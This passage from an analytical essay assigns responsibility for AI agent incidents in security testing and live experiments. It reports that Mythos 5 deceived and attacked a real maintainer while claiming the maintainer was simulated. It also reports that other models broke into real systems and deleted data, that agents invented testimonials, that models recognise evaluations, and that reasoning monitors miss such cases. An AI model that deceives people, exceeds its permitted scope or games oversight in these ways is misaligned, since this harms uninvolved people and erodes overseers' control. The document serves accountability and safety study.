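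The table does not rank the models by how much restraint their developers trained into them. In the runs where GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5 did not attack, their written reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Opus 5 and the newer Anthropic models mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

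The newer Anthropic models also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that someone was testing their alignment (whether they reliably act as intended and respect limits). Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have better dispositions, or they may behave well because they think somebody is checking. AISI declined to choose between these explanations, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. The answer affects how much to blame Anthropic, because successors that really are safer would suggest that the company could have trained Mythos 5 better with methods it already had or was about to develop.

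### An honest mistake or a convenient one

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the challenge's designers had planted them. If the test had misled a careful model, most of the fault would be AISI's, but Anthropic would deserve more of the blame if the model tended to believe whatever allowed it to finish the task.

AISI investigated this question and published its findings on 23 October, the same day as Anthropic's assessment. Long-running agents periodically condense their earlier work into a summary and continue from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, removed some misleading wording, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue in a simulation for up to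 50 turns. Separately, they asked it whether continuing would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it continued attacking, or at least prepared an attack, in all 25 trials. Five other models also continued in situations where they said doing so would cause harm, though less consistently, and Opus 5.5 never continued.

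Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was not real. For example, it concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers keep such a file. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Weaker Anthropic models made fewer of these errors, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The team calls this "motivated reasoning" and suspects that training rewarded the model for reaching conclusions that let it complete its tasks.

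Another experiment helps to separate AISI's contribution from Anthropic's. When the team added a section to the summary telling the agent not to attack, Mythos 5 stopped in 22 of 25 trials and continued in three. AISI had given no instruction to leave outsiders alone in July, so this result suggests that such an instruction would have prevented most of what happened. It might have worked even better in the original prompt, where such rules normally go. But an agent that ignores a plain prohibition 12% of the time is a serious problem that its developer has to fix.

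Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling its model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". The company's first reaction, in August, was more guarded. It said that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

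Both investigations depend heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not match whatever produced its behaviour. AISI could not examine the training, so its theory about the cause rests on indirect evidence. Both investigators also had a stake in the answer, since AISI designed the test and Anthropic designed the model, which is a good reason for an outside review. AISI has been sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, so that METR can conduct one.

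### The causes AISI found in its own test

AISI wrote in August that its own design and configuration had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. It had deliberately allowed open internet access, having judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It did not monitor the runs as they happened. In the runs that AISI had misconfigured, the prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going outside its limits. The misconfiguration cannot explain all of the behaviour, because agents in some other runs had the instructions they needed and still attacked outsiders.

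AISI also said it had not told the agents to leave strangers alone because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. It was relying on the developer's work, as most customers do. Whether that is reasonable depends on the customer. A small charity that rents a model to run a puzzle game can hardly audit the model's character. But AISI exists because a developer's assurances about a dangerous model may be wrong, and it had removed the filters that would normally catch a mistake.

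AISI said this was the first time it had seen unprompted deception this severe aimed at a real person, according to a statement quoted by Out-Law, a legal news service. This counts in AISI's defence, but it had set agents a hacking challenge with open internet access, and the possibility that one might hack the wrong target was not remote.

### Anthropic's own tests

On 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its runs, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into real systems during its own security evaluations. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An outside partner had built Anthropic's test environments, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the environments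 connected to the internet. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access and did not state which systems were in scope.

The first search missed some transcripts. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, and then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as bad. Anthropic's *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (2026), published in September, describes how differently its models behaved:

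- Mythos 5 affected 15 outside systems and got into the database of a security company, while repeatedly stating that it was in a simulation.
- Opus 4.7 realised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it shared a name with the fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted records.
- An unreleased research model broke into the accounts of unrelated third parties and stopped when it realised that they were real. When Anthropic reran that part of the test, the model usually kept going, so the good ending may have been luck.
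- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it had been unable to abandon its task.

Anthropic was both experimenter and developer here, so it could not blame a customer. It could have blamed the partner that built the environments, and in July it came fairly close to doing so when it described the incidents as nearer to operational failures than model failures. In September it withdrew that interpretation. It wrote that it had relied too much on what the models said they believed, and that closer study showed they had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated. Companies seldom revise an account in a way that makes their own product look worse, so the second version is easier to believe. Anthropic still thought that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been properly isolated.

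The same assessment shows how much the missing filters mattered. Anthropic tested the filters it ships with Fable 5, a model it sells to the public, and found that they would have blocked all three main incidents. A different monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it too treated the model's claims to be in a simulation as true.

Anthropic arranged for METR to investigate these incidents as well, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts and to employees who may share confidential information.

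### Dividing the responsibility

The argument that Anthropic shares responsibility for the AISI incident starts with the evidence it already had. It had observed milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models and described them in the documents it publishes with new releases. It also had a transcript of a much more specific warning sign, Mythos 5's intrusion in Anthropic's own tests, which took place before the model's release in June and weeks before AISI's runs in late July. Nobody at Anthropic had found the intrusion because the company generally checked only a sample of its evaluation transcripts afterwards. If it had read that transcript at the time, it could have warned AISI that this model attacks real systems when it has internet access and no filters.

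Anthropic also had power over the conditions of the test. AISI could turn the filters off only because the developers trusted it to do so. iTnews reports that Anthropic also supplies Mythos 5 without those filters to partners outside government, through an invitation-only programme for defensive security work. AISI says the public cannot get the models in the form it tested, but this programme makes that less reassuring for Mythos 5.

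The developer is also the only party that can change the model for everyone. AISI can secure its own laboratory, but the next tester or customer will receive a model with the same tendencies. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes some of this work. Models learn partly by attempting tasks in automated training environments, and some of these reward cheating. During a pause of about a month in the spring, Anthropic flagged over 10% of its environments for various problems. It admits that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left flawed environments in use for longer. In an experiment, its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating, and in simulations that model attacked outside systems to succeed at its tasks. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws contributed to the real incidents, although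 it found no single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.

However, AISI could have prevented the harm much more easily than Anthropic, by closing the internet connection, watching the runs or adding a sentence to the prompt. Anthropic could not simply remove a tendency whose origin it still does not fully understand. It had also supplied the model for a legitimate purpose to an expert body that knew the filters were off. Testing a model's hacking skills is more like handling fireworks than burning Matthias's candle, because the person who lights fireworks is expected to clear the area first.

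For these reasons, AISI seems to bear the larger share of the responsibility for what happened in July. Anthropic's share is still substantial because it failed to notice a warning in its own records. The developer would bear more of the responsibility if the experimenter were a small team using a public model with its filters on, since such a team has less reason to expect an attack and fewer means of preventing one.

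Some of this responsibility does not need to be divided. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent models from causing harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected". Anthropic holds that Claude "should behave appropriately when other layers fail". Each organisation thus accepted full responsibility for the part it controlled, and the other's failure does not reduce that responsibility. Both can owe the maintainer a full explanation, and AISI could not have fully explained the model's training.

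Compensation is different, because a victim should not be paid twice for the same harm. If the malicious code had caused damage, AISI could have compensated the victims and then recovered part of the cost from Anthropic, much as an organisation can settle with its own researcher afterwards.

A developer that had to pay a large share of the cost of accidents in AISI's laboratory might stop lending it models without filters, and the public would then learn less about what those models can do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies hand over their models. It depends on their goodwill. This is a good reason to cap what developers pay when a public body tests their models, but not to excuse them from explaining what went wrong or warning testers about known problems. Dependence on goodwill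 could also make a tester reluctant to blame a developer, although AISI did publish a very unflattering account of Mythos 5.

### What developers ask of customers and testers

Developers' usage policies generally forbid hacking, fraud and spam, and their commercial terms generally make customers responsible for how they use the model. Holding customers responsible is fair enough when they decide to send spam, but less fair when the developer's training helps cause an agent to do something forbidden that its user never asked for.

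Such terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. A customer can promise to cover a developer's losses, but the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive had no agreement with Anthropic. The ordinary rules are of little use in security testing, because the tester's job is to have the model attempt things the usage policy prohibits.

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models and, before resuming them, asked every organisation that tests such models with weakened filters to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test must run in an isolated environment with no internet access, and the tester must verify this before each evaluation. The tester should first have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close human supervision, and should confirm that the challenge can be solved. Prompts must state what is in and out of bounds.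 Anthropic wants boundaries written as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"), because a model that finds such a claim to be false may start to doubt whether anything else is real. A monitor must follow each run and end it if the agent leaves its permitted scope.

Most of this work falls to the tester, but Anthropic also took on some responsibility. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes astray. It would be hard for a company that helps decide whether a test is safe enough to go ahead to disclaim responsibility for the conditions afterwards. The rules are also evidence that Anthropic could have set conditions earlier. That alone does not prove that it was negligent in July, and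 treating every improvement as an admission of fault would discourage companies from making any.

In *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance*, Raftari (2026) compares the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and proposes a broader set of duties. Raftari argues that safety has to cover the whole system, including the model, its tools, the network, the monitors, the people in charge and any outside partners, and recommends checks before each run, limits on the agent's tools and passwords, monitoring within and across runs, automatic stopping conditions, and new evidence of safety before testing resumes. Rules about permitted targets should be enforceable by software, since an instruction in a prompt does not block an agent's connections. Monitoring across runs would have been particularly useful at AISI, where later agents picked up what an earlier one had left.

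Some duties require both the tester and the developer. Raftari recommends giving an agent with an impossible task an acceptable way to finish, such as reporting that it is stuck or asking for help. The tester has to provide that option, and the developer has to train a model that will take it. Without such an option, an agent can cause harm. The early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outsiders after it could not abandon its task.

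Google's case shows why good training would not be enough. In May 2026, during tests by the security company Irregular, Google's Gemini accessed the systems of three real organisations through an internet connection that was not supposed to be there. Google said that the model stopped each time, but Raftari notes that it stopped only after the intrusion had happened. The public evidence on this case is mainly company statements to journalists, which is not enough to tell whether Gemini is more cautious than Mythos 5.

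Governments have so far focused on the tester. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, issued in November 2026, tells organisations that test agents with reduced safeguards to limit permissions, rehearse emergency shutdowns and plan for incidents. It warns them not to rely only on prompts or on a model's built-in safeguards. A tester who has read it would find it hard to argue, as AISI could in July, that explicit limits had seemed unnecessary because of alignment training.

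### AISI's reforms

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident and promised three changes before resuming them. It would control internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they ran, and reconsider how it designed the tests and their environments. Staff would have to justify internet access each time instead of granting it by default, and they would check that an agent could solve each task by the intended route. These measures address the causes AISI found in its own conduct, including the misconfigured prompt.

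By 1 October AISI had made all three changes, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, and was able to resume most of its evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes these changes as a first phase, with more work to do. The new controls should protect uninvolved people from AISI's future tests even if the next model behaves as recklessly as Mythos 5 did.

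AISI has less influence over how companies train their models. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on 12 October 2026, it offered to work with developers on shared practices that could later inform formal technical standards, and said it was not seeking to impose requirements on them.

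## The case for live experiments, and what they cost strangers

AISI's staff now have to justify internet access each time they give it to an agent. Defenders of live experiments believe there is often a good reason to give it. They argue that agents will act among real people whether or not researchers study them, and that simulations miss much of what happens when agents do. They would rather researchers found a problem in a monitored experiment than have the public find it first.

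### Why researchers want live access

Adam Binksmith, replying to Willison after the email to Rob Pike, said the AI Village wants to know how well agents can do real tasks, such as running a merchandise shop or organising an event in person. Both require dealing with other people, so the team gives each agent a Google Workspace account. AISI reasons similarly about security tests. A capable human attacker would have internet access, so an agent tested without it might look less dangerous than it is.

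In *My pitch for the AI Village*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo announced a $100,000 donation to the project, which was partly his idea. He guessed that AI safety funders should spend about $4 million a year on it. In an ordinary benchmark the problem is already broken into parts, whereas agents in the Village have to work out what a vague goal requires. They can also recruit humans to help, as they could in real life. Kokotajlo expected long, open-ended runs to reveal abilities and failings that nobody had thought to test for, and he expected the public to learn more from watching agents than from reading scores. A funder commenting on Manifund agreed that the scientific benefit could be large, but thought it would be hard to turn impressions of the models' personalities into something useful.

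Readers of the pitch objected that $4 million was a lot to spend on measuring capabilities. One worried that AI companies would use such tests as a target for making agents more capable, and that imitators would care less about safety. Kokotajlo admitted this was his main concern too, but he was betting that a better-informed public would make better decisions. Neither these objections nor his list of drawbacks mentioned the people the agents would write to. At the time, four clumsy agents were running for two hours a day, so few strangers had heard from them.

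Agents have since become common. Shapira and colleagues note that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, registered 2.6 million of them in its first weeks, and argue that researchers still have little evidence about which failures emerge when agents deal continuously with real people. That is a good reason to study agents, but researchers are still responsible for the spam their agents send, even if other people send spam too. An experiment prevents harm elsewhere only if somebody acts on its findings. The AI Village's own team did not stop the emails until more than a month after reporting its agents' false claims, and ten months after that report, iLands' agents were filling strangers' inboxes.

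AISI's incident had more effect, because AISI and Anthropic both tightened their rules for testing. AISI called what it had found "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover" and said that it had surfaced in a controlled evaluation. That overstates the control, since nobody was watching the runs. The test was also designed to measure something else, so AISI learned only by accident how agents treat strangers. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends the experiment as "good science and reasonable practice", but he adds that dedicated monitoring should have been running from the start. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says, "You just don't test without monitoring." The argument for monitored experiments therefore does little to justify this one.

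### What the live runs found

Some of the AI Village's findings depended on real people. Its agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the later models were much more capable. Tekofsky attributes the drop mainly to people being less excited to follow along. Simulated donors would not have shown that loss of interest. The angry reaction to the Christmas emails also surprised the team, so any simulated recipients it had written would probably have responded pleasantly.

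Other findings did not require strangers. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people, and the other agents believed it existed for more than eight hours, all within their own group chat. The false story about Heifer International grew out of two real refusals, but staff could have written those refusals themselves and collected the agents' emails in a closed mailbox. Some emails accidentally went undelivered, and Tekofsky could study the false claims in them just as well as in the emails that arrived.

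A better argument for live access is that models increasingly recognise tests. According to O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness*, frontier models can reliably distinguish evaluations from real use, and some adjust their behaviour to appear weaker or safer. In April 2026 AISI described an agent it had placed in a closed environment on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

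Running agents in the real world only partly solves this problem. By late 2025 the Village's agents more often assumed that they were in training or a test, and Tekofsky quotes Gemini 3 Pro saying it was New Year's Eve "in this simulation". Mythos 5 also treated real people as characters in its exercise. An experimenter can therefore expose strangers to an agent and still not see how it behaves when it believes they are real.

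Live runs seem most useful for discovering behaviour that nobody thought to look for. They are a poor way to measure how often it happens, because conditions change from week to week. AISI obtained its attack rates from simulations based on the earlier live incident.

### How much time the emails took

Binksmith thought that the emails had wasted very little of anyone's time. A rough calculation for the autumn and Christmas emails together needs only a few assumptions:

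- The autumn campaigns delivered 40 emails, which is one reading of "a few dozen".
- Each of the 157 acts of kindness that the agents had counted by Christmas Day was a delivered email. This is probably too high, because some agents answered viewers' requests or gave technical help instead.
- A typical recipient spends two minutes reading the message, working out what it is and deleting it. A recipient who looks up the project or writes back spends ten.

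This gives about 200 delivered emails. The last row of the table shows what would happen if all 300 autumn emails had reached someone, which is more likely with newer agents. Opus 4.5, for example, found a working address for Pike.

| Emails delivered | Minutes each | One project | A thousand projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 6.7 hours | 6,700 hours |
| 200 | 10 | 33 hours | 33,000 hours |
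| 460 | 10 | 77 hours | 77,000 hours |

On the lowest estimate, the AI Village took less than one working day of strangers' time in total, so Binksmith was right about the minutes. At 1,800 working hours a year, a thousand such projects would take nearly four years of full-time work on that estimate, or about 43 years on the highest. These figures cover only about three weeks of emailing, and projects that emailed at the same rate all year would take roughly 17 times as much time.

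Some people would bear much more of the burden than the average. After writing to Pike, Opus 4.5 considered three other famous programmers, Brendan Eich, Linus Torvalds and Ken Thompson. Other agents with the same model and goal would probably choose many of the same people. If each of the thousand projects sent Pike a single email complimenting him, he would spend 33 hours, most of a working week, deleting them.

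Minutes are also a poor measure of some harms. Pike's anger certainly lasted longer than it took him to read the email. When a volunteer or a charity worker loses ten minutes, the people they were helping lose something too. Anyone who receives several of these emails may later doubt a sincere note from a stranger. The total also leaves out any pleasure the emails gave, though there is little sign of any. In a later experiment that Willison (2026) criticises, the recipients could not simply delete what an agent sent them. The agent sent suppliers repeated emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and gave the police a document that they had to send back for revision.

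Deception does not fit into the sum. A charity that spent ten seconds reading the false claim that Heifer was using the agents' tool, and then ignored the email, lost almost no time. But the agents had still tried to deceive it to win its support, and it would be odd to call the attempt acceptable because it failed.

### The consent objection

Some critics would object to the emails even if the total were tiny. On the forum Hacker News, the user benatkin thought the email to Pike was nice enough and the AI Village was a decent attempt at exploring what agents do with resources. Another user, dragonwriter, replied that legitimate research "would not involve real humans being impacted directly by it without consent". This is a moral objection, whatever an ethics board might require, and it would apply equally to a hobbyist.

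Suppose someone takes a small coin from each of 200 coats in a cloakroom. Nobody will miss a coin, but the owners did not agree to give it and get nothing in return. The thief cannot justify the theft just by pointing out how little each owner lost, because any number of later thieves could use the same excuse.

People often write to strangers, and someone who publishes an address expects to hear from a few. Recipients came to tolerate this when each message took a person time to write, which limited how many each sender wrote and gave recipients some reason to think the sender meant it. Agents remove that limit, so the custom gives less support to defenders of live experiments who argue that an agent's email is not a theft.

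A second reply is that the recipients do gain, because they belong to a public that will have to live with agents. This benefit is real but small, and a few people bear the burden of providing it to everyone. Societies sometimes make that trade, as with jury service, but a legislature imposes that duty and voters can object, whereas three people at a charity have no such authority.

A harder argument to answer is that asking strangers for permission would take up as much of their time as the thank-you note. An experimenter cannot sensibly seek consent for unsolicited email by sending 200 people an unsolicited email. This rules out asking each recipient individually, but people could still sign up beforehand.

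The objection probably goes too far if it forbids every uninvited message. A single truthful, clearly labelled email seems acceptable when researchers need the answer and cannot get it from willing people. The Christmas emails do not meet that standard, because the agents could have spent the week helping viewers who had asked for help, as some agents did. The approval rule Binksmith describes reflects part of the objection, because the person who gives up the time should also be the one who benefits under that rule.

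### What the alternatives would lose

Using simulated recipients protects strangers completely, but the experimenter can't observe real people's reactions, and a model that detects the simulation may behave better than it otherwise would. For many questions, these drawbacks are small. For example, a researcher can test whether an agent will invent testimonials by reading its drafts and perhaps giving it a few scripted replies, without sending anything to journalists.

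Recruited participants can give real reactions, but they are usually more patient than strangers. Village viewers often served as the agents' audience and customers, so the agents' sales and subscriber numbers are weak evidence of how they would do with an indifferent public. Consent also doesn't remove the burden on participants. In *PRIMARY HOPE* (Schiavo), a willing helper recounts sending the agents three emails within 24 hours, unaware that they were offline. Agents that do their own recruiting also need supervision. When they signed up 39 people for a study they had designed, staff had to stop them from unintentionally misleading participants about payment and ethics-board approval. The study had no control condition, so it is doubtful that the participants' time produced useful findings.

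An opt-in list would keep some of the surprise. People could agree to receive messages from agents over the next six months without knowing when, from whom or about what. The mail server could deliver messages to addresses on the list and hold the rest, and the experimenter would still see whom the agent had tried to reach. Enthusiasts would sign up more readily than overworked maintainers, so the list would underrepresent the people who mind these messages most. Paying participants could reduce this bias. At $50 an hour, the 33 hours in the table's middle row would cost about $1,700, compared with the roughly $10,000 a month that the Village spends on computing and infrastructure.

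Labelling takes almost no effort and deals with deception about who is writing. In the 1980s, Pike fooled many readers of an online singles group with a program called Mark V. Shaney. Language Log explains that the program, which Bruce Ellis coded, chose each word at random from those that had followed the previous two words in the group's earlier messages. A label would have removed most of the grounds for complaint, since the readers had come to the group to read what strangers wrote. The email to Pike was labelled, but it arrived uninvited in his own inbox. Recipients see such a label only after they have opened the message and it has begun to take up their time.

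A label should include the address of a human who can stop the agent, since complaints in the Village went to the agents' own inboxes. Labeling may also put experimenters at a disadvantage. Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* reproduces an email in which an agent complains that websites block bots that declare themselves exactly as they block those that don't. If that is generally true, an experimenter who labels an agent will get less done than one who hides it, unless platforms start to treat labeled and hidden agents differently.

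Willison wants a human to review any action that affects other people before an agent takes it. Of the alternatives, this would most directly have prevented the email to Pike. With review, the experimenter can no longer observe what happens when an agent's messages go out unchecked, but still has a record of everything it tried to send. Reading all 460 or so drafts from the autumn and Christmas at two minutes each would have taken the Village's staff about 15 hours. That is more than the lowest estimate of the time strangers lost, 6.7 hours, but it would have been the time of people who had chosen to run the experiment. The reviewers would also have to check facts, because someone who did not know that Heifer had refused the tool could easily have approved an email saying that the charity was using it.

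## The view that research-ethics rules already apply

Willison wanted a human to check each message before an agent sent it. Most universities require an earlier check for studies of people: an ethics board must review the study before it starts, when harm can still be prevented and not just blamed on someone or compensated. Some critics of live experiments think agent experiments belong under the same rules. In their view, an experimenter whose agent interacts with strangers is experimenting on those strangers, so the investigator and the institution owe them what they would owe any other research subjects. da_grift_shift, the Hacker News critic who traced the AI Village's funding, compared the Christmas emails to a University of Minnesota study of Linux developers.

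### How ethics review works

The main American research-ethics regulation is the Common Rule (45 CFR 46), which many federal departments share. Its principles come from the Belmont Report, which a national commission published in 1979 after well-known abuses in medical and behavioural research. According to HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), an institutional review board (IRB) needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. Members may not review projects in which they have a conflicting interest. The board can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and can suspend one that has caused unexpected serious harm to subjects.

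Before approving a study, the board must find that the design minimises the risks to subjects and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. It should not count the long-range effects of applying that knowledge. Kokotajlo's worry that AI companies would use the AI Village as a target for making agents more capable would therefore fall outside the board's review.

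Investigators normally need each subject's informed consent. They have to explain the purpose of the study, its foreseeable risks, the right to leave and whom to contact if something goes wrong. They can't use the consent form to escape liability for negligence. A review board can waive consent if the study meets five conditions. The table applies these conditions to the AI Village's Christmas emails, assuming the recipients counted as subjects.

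| Condition for waiving consent | The Christmas emails |
|---|---|
| The risk is minimal, meaning no greater than the harm or discomfort of ordinary life | Met by a single labelled email |
| The researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver | Doubtful, because some viewers had asked the agents for help and others could have signed up |
| If the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably do without the identifying details | Doubtful, because the team could have studied the agents without publishing who received what |
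| The waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare | Mostly met, though the project would by default also publish a recipient's objection |
| Subjects receive further information afterwards, whenever appropriate | Easy to meet, at the price of another unsolicited email |

A board could reasonably have approved some version of this experiment, but it would probably have objected to letting agents pick recipients from the whole internet when willing viewers were available.

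Deception makes approval harder. Brief, harmless studies of consenting adults can be exempt from the rule, but studies that deceive subjects are exempt only if the subjects agreed beforehand to be misled or left uninformed. Without that agreement, researchers need the board to waive or alter the consent requirement, and the board may require them to debrief subjects by telling them afterwards what really happened.

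AI agents often deceive people without anyone having planned it. The Village's agents invented testimonials from teachers, though its staff never told them to. For *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024), researchers sent Linux developers fixes for 32 possible bugs, and their faculty's ethics committee granted a waiver because the researchers would not deceive the developers. An experimenter using an agent could not honestly promise that, or tell the committee what form a deception might take.

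### Why many agent experiments fall outside the rules

All these protections are for human subjects. A human subject is a living individual about whom an investigator obtains information by intervening or interacting with them or by using identifiable private information. Interaction includes communication, and intervention includes manipulating someone's environment for research purposes. Stanford's guidance page *Human Subject* (2021, updated May 2025) gives the same definition.

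An agent's email reaches a living individual, but the words "about whom" are harder to satisfy because the experimenter wants to learn about the model. If the team records only what the agent wrote, it has arguably studied nobody, even if many people read the emails. A team that also collects and analyses recipients' reactions is learning something about people. Under Binksmith's Christmas goal, for example, an act counted only once the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it, so recipients' reactions were the measure of success. The team has also communicated with the recipients, even though the agent sent the messages, just as researchers do when they send out a questionnaire with an automatic mailer.

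The AISI incident is harder to fit into the definition, because AISI was not studying the maintainer whom Mythos 5 tried to deceive and had not intended its agents to contact outsiders. The definition therefore gives less protection to a person an agent attacks than to one who receives a thank-you note from an agent.

The activity also has to be research, which the rule defines as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. Testing and evaluation can qualify. The AI Village, which publishes its findings, would probably qualify. The anonymous operator behind the attack on Shambaugh also called their project an experiment, but telling a bot to fix bugs and watching what happens is not really systematic.

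Even research that clearly involves human subjects may fall outside the Common Rule, which covers research that a participating federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The AI Village's grant and donations were private, Anthropic was a company testing its own products, and AISI belongs to the British government, so the rule would not ordinarily bind any of them. The rule treats student investigators like professional ones, but it does not cover a student's project with no federal involvement either.

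Many universities review more research than the law requires. They could once "check the box" on their assurance to the federal government and so commit to applying the rule to all their research, whoever funded it. The revised rule removed that option. According to CITI Program's *Final Rule Impact on IRB and Institutional Operations* (2019), institutions may still follow the rule for all their research, but the federal assurance now covers only research that the government conducts or sponsors. A privately funded agent experiment might therefore need a board's approval at a university but not at a charity.

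### Flawed patches for Linux

In August 2020, Kangjie Lu, Qiushi Wu and Aditya Pakki of the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into the Linux kernel, the core of the open-source operating system. They used false identities to send the maintainers patches (proposed changes to the code) that looked helpful but introduced a flaw. They called these patches "hypocrite commits".

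The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) lists four patches, sent between 9 and 21 August, one of which turned out to be valid. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a count of five patches, sent from two invented accounts. In both counts, three patches were faulty, and the maintainers accepted none of those three.

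In *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021), the three researchers said they had not asked the maintainers for permission because the maintainers would then have watched for the patches. The researchers had presented the work as a study of the patching process. The university's IRB decided that it was not human research and issued a letter saying so, apparently after the patches had been sent.

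Readers argued about that decision in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), an article on the Linux news site LWN. One commenter, rmayr, was among four researchers who had complained to the conference due to publish the paper. He considered it intentional research on human subjects and counted the subjects' wasted time as harm. Another, epa, thought people were trivialising real abuses. He argued that if a bad patch was an experiment on humans, anyone who posted a provocative comment to see the reaction would need an ethics committee. A third, tytso, wrote that the National Science Foundation, a federal agency, had funded the work through a grant. If so, the Common Rule applied to the study, and the board still found no human subjects for it to protect.

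The dispute escalated in April 2021, when the same research group sent five poor patches that came from an experimental bug-finding tool. The group submitted them in good faith, but kernel developers suspected another deception. According to TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches*, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman asked the community to stop accepting patches from the University of Minnesota and to review its earlier ones. In the university's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (21 April 2021), the heads of the department wrote that they had learned the details that day and had suspended the research. The researchers apologised and withdrew the paper.

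The open letter mentions that developers were reverting and re-evaluating 190 other patches from the group, and an LWN reader counted 85 developers thanked in the official report for the re-review. The maintainers spent very little time reading the four small patches. Most of the work arose because they could no longer assume that anything from the university was sincere. Agents that write to strangers in a university's name could damage trust in the same way.

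The Linux Foundation's advisory board later wrote guidelines for researchers. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis* reports that, under these guidelines, the kernel's developers consent to researchers approaching them with good-faith contributions. A community can thus announce in advance what it will accept, so researchers don't have to contact its members to ask whether they may contact them. But Shambaugh's project, matplotlib, had also published its conditions, and the agent ignored them.

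### Privacy questions from people who did not exist

Later in 2021, researchers at Princeton University and Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handle requests under the European and Californian privacy laws, which let people ask what data a company holds about them. They sent websites automated emails from invented people, asking how the site would process such a request. Some of the emails cited the section of the California code that sets a 45-day deadline for answering.

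Some of the people who received the emails ran small sites that the Californian law did not cover. They thought the email was the first step in a lawsuit, and some sought legal advice. Princeton's IRB had determined that the study was not human-subjects research because it concerned websites' practices and did not ask for personal information. In December, after many complaints, the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised, stopped the emails and promised to delete the responses.

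In lecture slides on ethics in computer science, Jonker classifies the hypocrite commits and what he calls "CCPA spam", after the Californian law, as deception research with involuntary participants. The boards had instead considered what the researchers wanted to learn about, which in both cases was a process or an organisation.

A board that reasoned the same way would clear most agent experiments, because they study a model. The Princeton emails are an especially close precedent, since software sent them and a person had to deal with each one. But a finding of no human subjects means only that the board has no further say over a study, not that the study is acceptable. In both cases, the researchers later apologised for work that their board had cleared.

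### AI accounts on r/changemyview

Researchers at the University of Zurich could not make that argument, because they were studying people. To test how well AI could change opinions, they chose r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members where people post views and invite others to argue against them. The forum bans undisclosed AI-generated content. Ho reported the case in The Washington Post in April 2025 (*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*).

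The team tried to launch 34 accounts, but 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from other users. The other 13 posted about 1,700 comments. The researchers reported 10 to 15 posts a day, which must be the total for all 13 accounts, since 1,700 comments would take roughly four to six months at that rate. One account claimed to be a rape victim, and another claimed to be a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

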